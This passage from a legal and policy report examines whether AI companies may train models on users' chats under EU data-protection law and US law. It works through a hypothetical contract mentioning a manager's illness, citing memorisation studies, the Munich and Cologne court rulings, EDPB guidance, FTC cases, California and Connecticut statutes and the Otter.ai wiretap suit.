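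But a private fact can still appear many times. Ten employees might paste the same contract, or one might paste each new draft. The pricing formula is probably more exposed than the illness, because it would appear in every draft, invoice query and spreadsheet. A company might also train on the same chats several times.

The evidence closest to user chats comes from *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), which studied models further trained on customer conversations. At best, 67% of the single values the researchers extracted, such as phone numbers, were in the training data, as were 26% of the complete records of what a customer had asked for. When the researchers already had part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and just over 70%. The percentages don't measure how much of the training data was extracted, but they suggest that someone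 who already has part of the contract, such as a former employee or a rival bidder, is best placed to extract the formula.

Companies can use chats in the later stages of training, when they teach a model how to respond to users. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models can generate examples much closer in meaning to the data from those stages than one might expect. This is a greater risk for a business method, which a paraphrase can reveal, than for a phone number, which has to be reproduced exactly.

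None of these studies could test the chats people have typed into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders don't have the training data and don't know how often each chat appears in it or how much the companies' filters removed. A researcher who gets a plausible medical detail out of a chatbot usually can't tell whether it is real. The manager could tell, because they know whether they were ill, and this weakens Hamburg's argument that checking the output requires access to the training data.

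A failed attempt at extraction doesn't show that the information is absent from the model. Chatbots seldom reproduce training data in standard tests, but further training on new data can make them output memorised text, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). In one such experiment, ChatGPT produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Text that doesn't appear at the first attempt may also appear after many (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2026).

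Even when the odds are low for any one person, a model trained on many people's data can expose some of them. Suppose a company trains on a million email addresses that each appear once. At the Enron rate, which nobody has shown applies to a modern chatbot, about 1,700 of those addresses would be recoverable. The manager would probably be safe, but the model would fail the EDPB's test, which covers every person in the training data. A company that wants to call its model anonymous therefore needs much stronger evidence than a finding that leaks are rare.

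### The Munich ruling on memorised song lyrics

A German court has since considered whether a model can contain its training text, though under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions.

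The court largely agreed with GEMA in November 2025. It found that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court counted two acts of copying, one inside the model and one when the chatbot displayed the lyrics.

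The court also dealt with an argument much like Hamburg's. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court held that storing lyrics only as statistics in a model doesn't shield a company from liability if its chatbot reproduces substantial parts of them. It found that OpenAI, which had chosen the model's design and training data, was responsible, not the users who asked the questions.

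The ruling doesn't bind privacy regulators, and Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Well-known lyrics are also the kind of text a model is most likely to memorise, because so many websites repeat them. The manager could cite the case to rebut the claim that weights can never contain a text, but would still need evidence that the model had kept the note about their illness. The case would help the supplier less, because it concerned creative works and a pricing formula probably isn't one.

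## Finding a lawful basis for training under the GDPR

While the company stores the chat, the manager's name and illness are personal data, whatever the trained model contains, so the company needs a lawful ground to train on the chat. The GDPR lists six grounds, and three of them (legal duties, saving someone's life and public tasks) have little to do with a commercial chatbot. The others are consent, contract and legitimate interest. The EDPB notes that the GDPR doesn't rank them, so a company can rely on whichever one fits, but it must be able to show a regulator why that ground fits.

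### Why consent and contract fit badly

Consent has to be a free, informed and specific choice made by a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so leaving on a training switch that is on by default isn't consent. A company could ask every user and train only on the chats of those who agree, as Anthropic did until 2025, but it would probably get far fewer chats. Users can also withdraw consent at any time. The earlier training would remain lawful, but the company would have to stop using their chats and couldn't easily remove their effect from the model's weights.

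The bigger difficulty is that people can consent only for themselves. The employee can agree to training on their own remarks, but not on information about the manager's illness.

The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform an agreement with the person whose data is processed. The employee asked for a summary, which the AI company can write without training on the text. AI companies already sell business accounts on which they don't train by default. The manager has no agreement with the AI company, so this basis doesn't cover the manager's data.

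The remaining lawful basis is legitimate interest. In a 2025 case that the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought against Meta, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne saw no other ground for training on users' posts.

### Reusing a question as training data

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company can collect personal data only for purposes it has specified, and can't later use the data in ways incompatible with them. If an employee sends an AI company a contract to summarize, the company must explain why it can also use the text for training.

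A company can state training alongside its other purpose when it collects the data, in which case training needs its own lawful ground. Or it can decide on training later and argue that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It then has to consider how close the two purposes are, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people they describe, and which safeguards exist. Most of these factors weigh against training on a confidential contract that mentions someone's illness. Some German legal writers have treated compatibility as enough to justify AI training. The Cologne court disagreed, so a company that passed the compatibility test would still need a lawful ground.

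Anthropic avoided most of this difficulty in 2025 by leaving old chats out of its new terms unless the user resumed them.

The purpose also has to be specific. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators should expect a company to explain what type of model it is developing and what the model is meant to do. They may also ask whether the company plans to sell the model. A company that gives its purpose only as "to improve our services" has provided none of this information.

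The company must then tell people about the training, which it can do on screen for the employee. The manager is also entitled to notice, normally within a month, because the company obtained the manager's data from someone else. The GDPR makes an exception where individual notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB reads that exception strictly. A chatbot company would have a fair argument for using it, because to notify everyone named in millions of chats, it would have to pick out their names and look for their addresses, which means processing even more data about them. If the exception applies, the manager will probably never learn of the training.

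### The three steps of legitimate interest

A company that relies on legitimate interest must show that it has a legitimate aim, that it needs the data to achieve that aim, and that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. The Digital Omnibus would confirm that AI development can use this ground. Companies would still have to weigh their aim against people's interests and rights, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

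The aim can be commercial, but it must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, so a chatbot company should pass this step if it describes what it is building.

Necessity is harder to show. The training must serve the aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. Using personal data isn't necessary if the company could reach its aim with a model that involves none. Regulators also look at the amount of personal data, because the GDPR separately requires a company to use no more than it needs for its purpose. For example, the wording of real supply contracts might help a company train a model to summarise them, but the training doesn't require information about a manager's illness.

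The EDPB adds that the available alternatives may depend on whether the company deals directly with the people whose data it uses. A chatbot company deals directly with its users and could ask their permission before training. This makes it harder to argue that the company needs to train on everyone's data by default.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The result depends on how private the information is, how much of it the company uses, and whether the people are children or otherwise vulnerable. Using financial or location data can seriously affect people, even though the GDPR doesn't list either among its specially protected categories. Benefits to users count too, so the company can argue that a better chatbot helps the people whose chats improved it. That argument applies to the employee, but hardly to a manager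 who doesn't use the service.

If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards. Only those that go beyond its existing duties count. If the duty to minimise data already obliges it to mask the manager's name, masking the name earns no further credit. The EDPB's examples of extra measures include:

- an unconditional opt-out before training starts;
- a waiting period between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to act;
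- erasure on request even where the law doesn't require it;
- a way to report that a model has reproduced someone's data, with enough detail for engineers to repeat the leak and test a fix.

People also have a statutory right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest.

### What users reasonably expect

People's expectations matter a great deal in this weighing because few people know how a model learns. The EDPB considers whether the data were public, what relationship the person has with the company, what kind of service it is, and which privacy settings it offers. It also considers whether a user's input changes only that user's service or the model everyone uses. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot expects the chatbot to read it and perhaps remember it the next day, but has less reason to expect the contract to affect answers to strangers.

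Companies must tell users about the training, but the EDPB says that disclosing it in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect it. King and colleagues needed six documents to cover OpenAI alone, and no ordinary user would read that carefully. A clear question on the screen should count for more than a sentence in the policy.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override those of users who couldn't reasonably expect such large-scale processing, particularly children.

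Some companies seem to have given users so little warning that they can hardly have expected their data to be used for training. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch (2025) recounts that X users mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training Grok on their tweets by default. LinkedIn reportedly trained on user data before it updated its privacy policy.

### The Cologne ruling on Facebook and Instagram posts

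In the Cologne case, the court applied all three steps to Meta's use of its own users' data. Meta had planned to start training on European users' data in June 2024 but postponed it after regulators objected. In April 2025 it announced a new start date of 27 May. It would use adults' public posts, photos and comments, as well as their interactions with its AI. Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked for an emergency order on 12 May, and the court refused it on 23 May.

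The organisation had limited its application to public posts, so the court didn't decide whether Meta could train on people's chats with its AI. Because this was an emergency procedure, Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely right than wrong, and the judges couldn't refer questions to the Court of Justice.

Meta described its aim as an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help people plan a holiday or write a text, and suit regional habits. The court found this specific enough. On necessity, the consumer organisation proposed using anonymised data or synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had credibly shown that it had considered synthetic data and found it less suitable. The organisation also argued that Meta had to justify every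 item of data, but the judges rejected that standard as impossible to meet.

The court gave most weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them, so training on them would seldom cause new harm, such as social or professional consequences. It also relied on several safeguards. Meta had removed direct identifiers, notified users in its apps and by email, and given them about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The judges recognised that models can memorise personal data and that removing it later is difficult. However, they thought deleted data would fade because Meta told them it would leave that data out of future training.

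The court found that users could expect AI training only on posts from 26 June 2024 onward, the start date in Meta's first announcement, and that using older posts went well beyond the general product improvement users might have expected. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have set the date almost a year later, and he distinguished between improving an existing service and building a separate model that anyone can use. The court still let Meta use the older posts, because users could object and because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in AI. A company whose opt-out worked badly couldn't rely on that reasoning.

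People who appeared in someone else's posts had no such opt-out. The court accepted this but considered the intrusion fairly slight, partly because a model is unlikely to retain a fact that appears once and isn't used repeatedly in training. The Enron study supports this reasoning for most people, though it also found rare exceptions.

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) calls the decision convincing and argues that a blanket ban on using personal data would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. Pesch thinks the court allowed the training without understanding its risks. The judgment doesn't mention that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that others can build into their own products. A court can't assess what might leak from a model, or to whom, without knowing how people will use it. She also criticises the weight the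 judges gave to a press release from Ireland's regulator. The release was one page long, came out the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR.

A separate claim against Meta concerned the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms can combine personal data across their services. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had seemed ready to rule against Meta on this claim, but the court held that the ban covers only deliberate linking of the same person's data. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, but the reversal suggests that the question was closer than the judgment implies.

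### Health information and other special category data

The GDPR forbids processing data on health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest isn't on the list, so a company can pass all three steps of that test and still break this rule. The Court of Justice reads the ban broadly, to cover information from which someone could infer a person's health, whatever the company's intentions. If a company collects a dataset as a whole and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the ban.

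Meta relied on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Cologne court accepted this for users' posts about their own health, but not for posts about someone else's health, because nobody can waive another person's protection.

For those other people, the court relied on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice on search engines. A search engine can't check every page it indexes for sensitive data, so the ban applies to it only once someone asks it to remove a result. The Cologne judges thought the same should hold for AI training that doesn't target sensitive data. Otherwise, they argued, nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large datasets, and the lawmakers who wrote the AI Act can't have intended that.

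The comparison has a serious weakness. A search engine can drop a result as soon as someone asks, but a company can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. People also can't look through a training set the way they can search for their own names, so a right that depends on their making a request does little for those who don't know their data is there.

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise's *Cologne ruling*. Pesch objects that the court in effect allowed the use of sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest, which the GDPR doesn't permit. She adds that such data can introduce biases into a model that other organisations may use for hiring or official decisions. The judges said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring questions to the Court of Justice.

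### What courts and regulators did next

The decision is final as an emergency ruling, but heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties can still bring full proceedings. A second emergency application failed in August 2025. The Dutch foundation SOMI had asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, which had already begun. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that the court rejected the application for lack of urgency. In the court's view, SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. The case therefore does not help determine whether the training was lawful, but it shows that anyone who wants to stop a training run has to act quickly.

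Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, didn't prohibit the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working. Hamburg's commissioner had announced at the Cologne hearing that he would move to stop Meta in Germany, but he dropped the plan after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. According to Pesch's sources, he also abandoned his office's earlier view that language models contain no personal data, which would remove the main official support for that view.

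Meta confirmed in its objection form that it also trains on people's interactions with its AI, a practice the Cologne court hadn't examined. According to the form, which Pesch quotes, Meta leaves private messages between friends and family out of training unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI. Someone who has never used Meta's AI can therefore lose control of a private message if a friend asks the AI to summarize it.

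### What the draft guidelines on web scraping add

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the legitimate interest test to web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, expected no final version before the end of the year.

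The guidelines don't cover data that a company already holds, such as its own users' chats, though the EDPB points out that the GDPR still applies to that data. But they give the fullest account of the safeguards European regulators now have in mind. Before collecting anything, a company should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what it needs, and filter out certain kinds of data. It should also leave out websites that structurally contain such data or that clearly oppose scraping. It should then delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible and take steps against memorisation. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* describes the draft's example of a voice-cloning tool whose developer adopts no safeguards and therefore can't rely on legitimate interest.

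In the draft, the EDPB also accepts that the search engine ruling can be relevant to training that involves sensitive data, but only if collection of the data is "incidental and residual" and the company has taken measures to prevent both collecting and spreading it. This is narrower than the Cologne court's approach because the company has to act before anyone complains.

In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), France's regulator, CNIL, likewise treats legitimate interest as the usual ground for scraping, with additional measures to protect people. The US campaign group EPIC told the EDPB that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful and that the draft guidelines should say so more firmly. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that companies may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn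 it, but doesn't always adjust its requirements to match.

Chats differ from scraped pages in ways that help the company with its users and hurt it with everyone else.

| | Scraped public page | Chat with a pasted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone read it before the training? | Yes | No |
| Can the company inform or ask the person who supplied it? | Rarely | Yes, on screen |
| Can someone named in it discover that it exists? | Often, with a search engine | Hardly ever |
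| Do the draft guidelines cover it? | Yes | No |

According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the guidelines effectively rule out consent for scraping because a scraper usually has no contact with the people on the page. Individual notice may be impossible too, but the scraper must still publish a general notice, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*. A chatbot company can reach every account holder, so it has fewer excuses for not seeking consent or giving individual notice. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons on the guidelines thinks a platform that has told users about wider uses of their content is likely to be in a stronger position on AI training.

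For the people named in chats, training on chats compares poorly with training on scraped web pages. The draft treats limiting collection to freely accessible pages as a safeguard, and REVERA's summary adds excluding content behind a login. Nearly everything people type into a chatbot would fail that test. It would be odd if a company had to avoid scraping a members-only forum but could freely train on a confidential document that a user had uploaded.

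### When a business customer's AI company trains for itself

If the contract instead goes into a business account, the AI company is normally a processor, which must follow the customer's instructions. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use, whatever the agreement calls it. An AI company does this when it trains its general model on a customer's chats. It then needs its own lawful basis and must itself meet the duties on notice, purpose and sensitive data.

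An AI company can remain a processor, however, if the manufacturer hires it to adapt a model solely for the manufacturer's use. The manufacturer must then find the lawful ground. The EDPB expects the parties to work out these roles before processing begins.

The change of role also creates duties for the customer. If the manufacturer agrees to share its chats for training, it is passing personal data to another controller for that controller's own purposes. It needs a lawful ground, must tell the people concerned, and needs an exception for any health data. Permission in the vendor's terms is not a lawful ground. An employee's feedback can also pass information about the manager's illness to a new controller, without anyone at the firm having decided to share it.

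If the AI company trains without permission, it breaks the manufacturer's instructions, but the manufacturer would still have to show that it chose a vendor offering sufficient guarantees and that its agreement limited what the vendor could do with the data. This would be difficult if the manufacturer had never asked about training.

An employee who uses a personal account for work leaves the manufacturer worse off, because there is no processor agreement. The manufacturer may have to answer for the disclosure as soon as the employee pastes the contract, even if the AI company never trains on it. The GDPR doesn't regulate purely personal activities, so someone at home who asks a chatbot about a sick friend has no duties to the friend under it, but the AI company still has them.

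### Applying the test to the pasted contract

Suppose the employee used a personal account with training switched on. The AI company has the strongest case for training on what the employee wrote, such as the complaint that the supplier is overcharging. The company can state a clear aim and argue that a model learns things from real questions that it doesn't learn from invented ones. If it also told the employee plainly about the training and offered a working opt-out, a regulator would probably accept legitimate interest as the lawful basis.

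Training on the manager's name and phone number is harder to justify. The manager didn't supply them to the company, had no notice and couldn't opt out. The Cologne court excused similar gaps for people in other users' posts, but those posts were already public. This contract was confidential, so its release could cause the new social or professional harm that the court thought unlikely. The company also doesn't need these details to train a better model, so training on them unmasked would probably fail at the necessity step. It should remove them or replace them with invented ones.

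The company would find it hardest to justify using the information about the manager's illness. The manager hasn't consented or made the illness public. The company could argue that it collected the note incidentally, but under the EDPB's draft it would need measures to keep such information out. A filter like OpenAI's public one wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't look for health details. Training on the unedited note would probably be unlawful unless a court extended the Cologne court's reasoning from public posts to private documents.

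The pricing formula is almost irrelevant here, because the balancing step weighs the interests of individuals, not those of the supplier's business. It could matter indirectly, because an aim has to be lawful to count as legitimate. The EDPB mentions breaches of intellectual property rights among the things regulators may consider, and someone could argue that misusing a trade secret should count too. Even if that argument succeeded, it would strengthen the manager's complaint about personal data but would not give the supplier a claim under the GDPR.

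## Checking the same use against United States law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, although Congress is considering one, the SECURE Data Act. An AI company there doesn't need a lawful basis to train on a chat, as it would under the GDPR. It can generally use what people enter unless a particular law or its own promise prevents it, so a person who objects usually has to find a rule that the company has broken. Such rules come from the FTC, the states, laws for particular industries and, in a recent run of lawsuits, wiretapping statutes written in the 1960s.

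### Broken promises and changed terms

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

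If a company promises not to train on chats and then trains on them anyway, deception is the easier charge to prove. In January 2024, FTC staff warned firms that sell access to AI models that they must keep such promises wherever they make them, including in advertisements and online marketplaces. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC had earlier acted against a company that claimed to use facial recognition only on people who turned it on, without mentioning that this was true only in some places. An AI company might run a similar risk if it told users that a setting controls training but hid the exception for feedback.

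The staff warning also covered business customers. A company that takes a customer's commercially important information may be using an unfair method of competition, which Section 5 also bans. The FTC can therefore act over the pricing formula as well as the manager's illness. European privacy regulators cannot act over the formula under the GDPR.

The FTC would have a harder time showing that training is unfair when the company has disclosed it. The employee could have turned it off, so any harm to the employee was arguably avoidable. The manager couldn't turn it off, but the FTC would still have to show that the training substantially harmed the manager or was likely to, and models seldom reproduce a fact that appears only once in their training data.

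The same rules apply when a company changes its terms. The FTC's 2024 warning about quiet, retroactive changes cited two earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had expanded the kinds of third parties that could receive data it already held.

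Anthropic's 2025 change looks fairly safe by this standard, because the company asked users on screen and mostly left old chats out. Resumed chats are the weakest point, since a user who adds one line to an old conversation may not realise that everything above it is now available for training. An American company can leave the training switch on by default as long as it describes the switch accurately and doesn't hide it, though that default wouldn't count as consent in Europe.

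### What the FTC enforces now

Both warnings date from the previous administration, and the FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, because the possibility of users misusing a tool didn't show that its maker had broken the law. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the result as less enforcement against AI technology itself and continued enforcement against false claims.

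False claims about training can still lead to a case. The FTC gave final approval to an order against Workado, which allegedly claimed that it had trained its detector of AI-written text on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. The case concerned accuracy rather than privacy, but a false statement that a model contains no customer data would be the same kind of claim.

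The closest recent privacy case involves the dating app OkCupid. In March 2026 the FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, despite a privacy policy that ruled this out. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, and no contract limited how it could use the photos. The company was Clarifai, a facial-recognition firm that trained models on the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

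The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting why they use personal data or what their privacy controls do. But it includes no fine, and Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, it doesn't require a compliance programme or notice to the people affected. The FTC brought the case almost twelve years after the 2014 transfer, and alleged that the companies had spent much of that time concealing what happened. A promise not to train on customer data is equally hard to police, because customers can't see when a company breaks it.

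In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed aims. Under the proposal, a company can change what customers expect by disclosing its aims, but a disclosure in fine print or deep in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC said much the same about privacy disclosures in its 2024 warnings, so its position on this point seems not to have changed with the administration. The FTC also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, but *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes an inquiry into safety incidents, not training data.

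### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to the GDPR. It applies to a for-profit business that operates in California and meets any one of three tests:

- It has annual revenue above about $26.6 million.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households a year.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

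The large AI companies easily exceed the act's revenue threshold. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that trains on its own users' recordings and doesn't sell them could fall outside the act.

The act protects California residents, and since 2023 it has fully covered information about people in their jobs. If the manager lives in California, their name and illness are personal information even though they appear in a business contract. The pricing formula isn't personal information, for the same reason as in Europe.

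At or before collection, a covered company must tell people what information it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. Its use of the information must then be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the original purpose, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Section 7002 of the California privacy agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) sets these limits. It requires the original purpose to fit what the person would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business and how clearly the business explained itself. A use that fails the test needs the person's consent.

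As under the GDPR, the employee's own remarks are more likely to be allowed than the note about the manager, who has no relationship with the company. But the act gives companies a ready-made purpose that the GDPR does not. Its list of business purposes, in the copy published by the compliance firm Prighter, includes "internal research for technological development and demonstration". A California company therefore has a stronger case, though it would still have to show that training on someone's illness was proportionate.

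Two of the act's best-known rights are of little help to the manager. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, so the employee can have their chats deleted, but the manager can't have the note deleted because the employee supplied it. The manager can also ask what the company holds about them, but would first have to learn somehow that there is a reason to ask.

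The right to opt out of sale applies when a business gives personal information to a third party for money or something else of value. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't selling those chats, so clicking "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" doesn't stop the training. The opt-out would apply if the company traded the chats to another developer.

### When the AI company works for a business

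If the manufacturer has a business account, the AI company can be its service provider, which is roughly what the GDPR calls a processor. California gives service providers more freedom than the GDPR gives processors to use a client's data for themselves. Even if the contract doesn't mention it, they can use personal information internally to "build or improve the quality of the services" they provide to that client, as long as they don't use it to perform services for someone else. myctrl.tools' *7050(a)(3)* reproduces the rule.

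It is unclear whether this allows a company to train a general model. The AI company could argue that a better model improves the service the manufacturer receives, and that other customers merely benefit from the same improvement. One of the regulation's examples gives this argument some support. A firm that sends marketing emails for its clients may improve the service it offers everyone by studying how recipients respond, but it can't use one client's mailing list to send another client's emails.

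That example doesn't clearly cover a language model. A finding that people open more emails on Tuesdays contains nothing about any recipient, while a model might memorise the manager's details and reproduce them for another customer. The rule therefore seems easier to satisfy if the company first removes personal information, or trains a model that only the manufacturer uses. A contractual ban on training would give the manufacturer more certainty than the default rule.

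The contract must also let the manufacturer take reasonable steps to check how the provider uses the information. Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors* lists manual reviews, automated scans, and audits or technical tests at least once a year as possible steps. Most customers couldn't make a large AI company let them inspect its training data, but they could ask for an outside auditor's report that covers the no-training promise.

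### California's answer on whether a model contains personal information

California has also legislated on whether an AI model can contain personal information, the question that divided the EDPB and Hamburg. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment that took effect on 1 January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A CPPA memo (2024) on the July 2024 version of the bill shows that it grouped such systems with compressed and encrypted files, which are also unreadable until someone processes them. Hamburg, by contrast, had relied on the difference between a model and an encrypted file.

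The amendment makes it hard for a company to argue in California that a model can never contain personal information, but it doesn't settle which models do. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, points to ambiguities in the wording. One difficulty is that the amendment refers to a "system", which could include the filters around a model. If a filter blocks every answer about the manager's illness, the company might say the system can't output that information, even though it remains in the weights. Another is that a model can output a correct phone number by guessing. The capability test is simpler than the EDPB's, but someone still has to find out what the model can produce.

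### State laws that deal directly with training

Since 1 July 2026, Connecticut's amended privacy act has required a company's privacy notice to say whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, according to Inside Privacy. BCLP adds that the statement must be clear and conspicuous. A notice that mentions only "improving our services" should therefore no longer be enough for Connecticut users.

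The same amendments extended the act to more companies. It used to apply mainly to those that handled the data of at least 100,000 consumers. American Legal Blogger (2025) reports that the threshold is now 35,000, and that the act also covers companies that process any sensitive data or offer personal data for sale. A small AI start-up that California's act doesn't cover could therefore still have to tell Connecticut residents about its training. Companies that change their privacy practices retroactively also have new duties, including notifying the people affected. Connecticut now has a written rule for changes that the FTC handles case by case.

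But disclosure doesn't limit the training, so a company can write "we use personal data to train large language models" and continue doing so. Connecticut's act, like most state privacy laws, also generally excludes people who deal with a company only as part of their job, so the manager may get less protection from it than an ordinary consumer would.

California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. The law has no revenue threshold, so it covers small developers that the privacy act leaves out. The manager or the supplier could learn from a summary that a developer trains on user chats, but not whether those chats included their contract.

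### Health, finance, school and children's records

Federal privacy laws for particular industries are stricter, but most depend on who holds the information. The health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. If a hospital gives an AI company patient records, the company can use them only as its agreement and HIPAA allow. HIPAA doesn't protect the same diagnosis in a supply contract, because neither the manufacturer nor the supplier is a healthcare organisation. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits how banks and other financial firms share customers' information and how recipients reuse it. FERPA restricts what federally funded schools can disclose from pupils' records, so a school's AI supplier generally can't use those records for its own training without consent.

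COPPA, the children's privacy law, applies to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or know they are dealing with one. These services need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. When the FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025, it said that giving children's information to outsiders to train AI isn't integral to a service and needs separate parental consent. In 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department charged Amazon with violating COPPA by keeping recordings of children's conversations with Alexa indefinitely. COPPA doesn't protect 13- to 17-year-olds, and several of the companies King and colleagues studied appeared to use these teenagers' chats.

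### Recording conversations for training as wiretapping

Wiretap law protects a conversation whatever its subject. If the manufacturer and the supplier discussed the pricing formula and the manager's illness on a video call that an AI tool transcribed, the law would cover both pieces of information. The federal Wiretap Act usually allows a recording if one participant consents. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Section 631 bans unauthorised interception of communications in transit, and Section 632 bans recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees.

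A participant can't be an eavesdropper under Section 631, so AI suppliers argue that they are only a participant's tool, like a tape recorder. Plaintiffs reply that suppliers, unlike a tape recorder, keep the conversation to improve their products. Some judges treat the supplier as a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own benefit, even if nobody shows that it did. A federal court in California took this approach in February 2025 in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI voice products (Goodwin, 2025). Another judge there followed it that August in a case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

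In January 2026, however, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim under the federal act against the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. Inside Class Actions reports that the court applied an exception for services operating in the ordinary course of business and regarded refining the AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to the phone service. If other courts agree, suppliers could defend much of their training as part of what the customer bought. The plaintiff made no claim under California's law, so the decision doesn't directly contradict the California rulings.

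**Otter.ai.** The suit over this meeting transcription service is the strongest test of the theory so far. One plaintiff, Justin Brewer, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where someone else was using Otter's notetaker. According to the complaint, as described in eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, he didn't know Otter would keep and use what he said. Otter could email participants before a meeting but didn't do so by default, and they would have had to read its privacy policy to learn about the training.

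Otter argued that it only provided a service for the meeting's host. In August 2026 the judge let the main claims proceed under the federal act, CIPA and Illinois' law on biometric data. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the allegation that Otter used conversations to develop its own models was enough to support the argument that it was an eavesdropper. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Otter could still win.

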